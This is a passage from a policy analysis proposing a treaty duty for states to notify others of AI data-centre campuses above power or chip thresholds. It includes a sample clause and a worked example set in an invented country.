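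The objection that a size threshold would also catch ordinary data centres is much weaker at 100 MW, since AI accounts for almost 60% of the power in the proposals that Uptime Institute counted for 2025. The drafter could also count only the power that supplies AI chips. Because a developer may not yet know what it will install, the site's total power should count until the developer gives the authority a figure for the AI chips. A company planning an ordinary data centre could then avoid the duty by filling in a form, and a company that lied on the form would be deceiving its own government.

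### Keeping the threshold up to date

As chips improve, a site can do more computing with the same power. The table below starts from 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2026, near the top of the range for the largest sites, and assumes this rises 40% a year, roughly the past trend for leading chips. Microsoft's planned Fairwater Wisconsin campus fits this fairly well. Epoch AI expected it to have about 5 million H100-equivalents when complete, which would be about 2,200 per megawatt with 2,263 MW in 2028.

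| Year | H100-equivalents at a 100 MW site | IT power needed for 120,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 120,000 | 100 MW |
| 2027 | 168,000 | 71 MW |
| 2028 | 235,000 | 51 MW |
| 2029 | 329,000 | 36 MW |
| 2030 | 461,000 | 26 MW |

By 2030, a developer could build a 99 MW campus with nearly four times the computing capacity of a similar site today without having to give notice. Better training methods weaken the threshold further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If both trends continued, a 100 MW site in 2028 could train a model that would require a site of more than 1,700 MW today.

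A threshold set at a fixed number of H100-equivalents would avoid the first problem, but it would also become outdated. A capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents was a world record in September 2024 and is now about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so a threshold at that level would cover more and more ordinary sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises existing legal thresholds for staying fixed while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

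One remedy is a scheduled review. MIRI's draft provides for a conference every three years. On the assumptions above, a 100 MW site would have 2.7 times as much computing capacity after three years, and a review doesn't guarantee a change. If a new figure needed ratification, as changes to the Convention's Appendix I do, it could take 13 years, as the second amendment did. By then a 100 MW site would have about 80 times as much capacity.

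States can update the threshold much faster if it is in a technical annex that they can change without ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for administrative and technical changes than for amendments. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a multilateral version from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require only a majority vote in a 15-member council for such a change.

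Some governments will dislike being bound by a figure they voted against, and parliaments may dislike losing their say. A treaty that only requires notice can let a state reject the new figure and remain bound by the old one, an exception that would be harder to make in a treaty that bans training.

The third remedy is to add a second threshold, measured in chips, which would adjust without a new decision. Notice could be due at 100 MW or at 150,000 H100-equivalents, whichever a site reaches first. On the assumptions above, sites would start to reach the chip threshold first in 2027, and by 2030 it would cover sites of about 33 MW or more. But the number of chips is hard to check from outside, and existing rules rely on companies' own reports of how much computation they use. It is probably best to put both thresholds in an annex and review them every year.

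### Who should receive the notice

Distance gives little protection against a powerful AI system, so every party should receive notice of a campus, not only the neighbours. Developers proposed 36 sites of more than 100 MW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2025. In an agreement with 45 parties, sending separate letters about that many projects to the other 44 would be wasteful, since it would take 1,584 letters a year. Each government could instead send one notice per campus to a secretariat, which could distribute it and keep the central register that the Convention lacks. Neighbours would keep their existing right to notice of pollution.

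Notice to every party could speed up a race, because a government that learns of a 1,000 MW campus two years before it opens has time to order a bigger one. This matters less if the company has already announced the project, and official notices could even calm rival governments. Developers proposed 181 GW of data centres in 2025, but by Uptime Institute's rule of thumb only about 45 GW will ever be used. A rival that believes the announcements will therefore expect about four times as much capacity as its neighbour will end up using. Notices can correct this only if governments also report when a project is scaled back or cancelled. For projects that aren't public yet, the objection holds and is a reason not to require notice before the permit stage.

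A register could also help an enemy choose targets. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft notes that Iran agreed to keep its working uranium centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and that Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. But the extra risk from a register of very large campuses is small, because other governments will find them anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect AI facilities above 10 MW, a tenth of the threshold proposed here, though they acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis. A drafter can reduce the risk by asking for the nearest town instead of coordinates and giving only governments access to the register.

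### When to give notice, and what to include

A drafter should keep the Convention's deadline, which requires notice no later than when the state informs its own public, and add a minimum period between notice and construction, such as 180 days. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so other states would have at least 18 to 24 months' warning before a site opened. The 180 days can run while the authority considers the application, so prompt notice need not delay the project much.

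It is harder to decide which step in the project should trigger the duty to notify. A request for grid power comes early, but many such requests are for projects that nobody will build. The sample clause below uses the first application for permission to build. Drafters still need to settle this choice, how to handle sites split between several companies or plots, and whether to treat campuses that train models differently from those that only run them.

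The notice needs no more than a page. It should give the planned final size of the campus as well as the size of its first phase. For example, DC Radar lists a campus at Strängnäs in Sweden that would start at 300 MW and grow to 750 MW over 10 to 15 years. The notice can give computing capacity as a broad range. The text of the duty should also adopt the narrow reading of Article 2(8), so that a state can withhold some details but not the notice itself.

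### Silence, consultation and missing notices

The Convention's penalty for not answering a notice would not suit AI campuses, because most recipients will only want to read the notice and file it. Recipients that don't answer should face no penalty, and they should still receive updates and be able to ask about later changes.

A failure to respond has more serious consequences in treaties that control training. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires a state to report a medium-sized training run in advance, and the run is approved by default if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days. MIRI's version instead requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A notice duty needs neither rule, because nobody has to approve the campus.

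A right to consult is worth keeping, but dozens of separate consultations would overwhelm a ministry. One round of written questions, followed by a joint meeting if several states want it, would be enough. The states could discuss how far the campus might grow, what safety precautions the operator will take, and whether to install equipment to check how the site is used. The other states would have no veto, as under the Convention.

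The procedure for handling a missing notice needs the biggest change. Under a size-based duty, the experts only have to check whether the planned site reaches the threshold, whereas the Convention's inquiry commission has to assess harm. They could do that from the permit file, the grid contract and the cooling design in weeks instead of months.

A satellite estimate will often be enough to start a case. Epoch AI's estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4 either way, so an estimate of 140 MW or more is fairly clear evidence that a site exceeds 100 MW, while a site estimated at 110 MW could be anywhere from about 80 to 150 MW. Public evidence is also much thinner for some countries. Only three of the 86 sites that Globaia charted are in China, and Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources.

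The duty won't help if the states with the largest campuses ignore it or never join. North America accounted for 64% of the power in proposals above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). That was down from 80% in 2025, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. An agreement without the United States would miss most of the proposed capacity, although the share it could cover is growing.

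### A sample clause

The following text puts these choices together. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. Each Party shall notify the secretariat of every AI campus planned on its territory that will reach either threshold in the Annex when all planned phases are complete.
2. Only IT power and computing capacity for AI chips count towards the thresholds. Until the developer has told the authority how much of the site will supply AI chips, all of its IT power counts.
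3. The Party shall send the notice within 30 days of the first application for permission to build, no later than it informs its own public, and at least 180 days before construction begins.
4. The notice shall give the nearest town, the owner and operator, the authority that will decide, the planned IT power and opening date of each phase, and a broad band for computing capacity. A Party may withhold a detail that a specific national law protects, but not the notice.
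5. The secretariat shall send the notice to all Parties within 7 days. Any Party may send questions within the next 60 days, and the notifying Party shall answer within a further 30 days. If three Parties ask for a meeting, it shall hold one. No Party loses any right by staying silent, and no Party may block the project.
6. The notifying Party shall report within 30 days if the planned IT power changes by a quarter or more, or if the developer abandons the project.
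7. A Party that believes a notice is missing may ask for it. If it receives none within 14 days, three independent experts shall decide within a further 45 days whether notice is due. If a Party refuses them evidence, they may count the whole site. Their decision is binding, and the notice shall follow within 7 days. The secretariat shall stop sending notices to a Party that does not comply.
8. The Parties shall review the Annex every year and may change it by a two-thirds vote. A change takes effect after 90 days, except for a Party that objects.

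Annex: The thresholds are 100 MW of IT power and 150,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

### A 400 MW campus under the clause

Suppose a developer wants to build a campus with 400 MW of IT power in Fantasia, the invented country in UNECE's guide. It plans four phases of 100 MW, all for AI chips. At the density assumed above for 2028, the finished campus would have about 940,000 H100-equivalents. If Fantasia follows the clause, the procedure might run like this:

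| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The developer applies for permission to build |
| 25 March 2028 | Fantasia informs its public and notifies the secretariat |
| 1 April 2028 | The secretariat sends the notice to all Parties |
| 31 May 2028 | The period for questions ends, and five Parties have sent some |
| 30 June 2028 | Fantasia answers, but withholds the customer's name under its trade secrets law |
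| July 2028 | Fantasia holds a joint meeting |
| 1 October 2028 | Construction begins |
| January 2030 | The first phase opens |

The other Parties have 21 months' warning before the campus opens. Arcadia, next door, asks at the meeting how large the site could become. A Party on another continent reads the notice and doesn't reply. In 2029 the developer adds a fifth phase of 100 MW. This raises the planned power by a quarter, so Fantasia has to report the change to all the other Parties, including the one that didn't reply.

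Suppose that Fantasia sends no notice. In April 2029 Arcadia's analysts study satellite images of the substation and the first cooling equipment, and estimate that the finished site will have 380 MW. If their method is as accurate as Epoch AI's, the true figure is probably between about 270 and 530 MW, well above the threshold. On 1 May Arcadia asks Fantasia for a notice.

Fantasia refuses on 15 May. It shows Arcadia a form in which the developer reserved 320 MW for ordinary cloud servers and only 80 MW for AI chips, and argues that this puts the campus below the 100 MW threshold. Arcadia can't disprove this from satellite images, so the case goes to the three experts, who have until 29 June.

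The experts ask for the electrical design and the chip order. The design supports the 80 MW figure. But the order is for new chips that provide about 2,350 H100-equivalents per megawatt. That comes to about 188,000 in total, above the second threshold of 150,000. The experts decide that notice is due, and Fantasia sends it on 6 July. If Fantasia had refused to hand over the order, the experts could have counted all 400 MW and reached the same result.

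Construction continues throughout, and the other Parties have about six months' warning instead of 21. If Fantasia ignored the decision, it would stop receiving notices about campuses in other countries. That would hurt a government that depends on those notices, but it would matter little to one with its own satellites and a good intelligence service.
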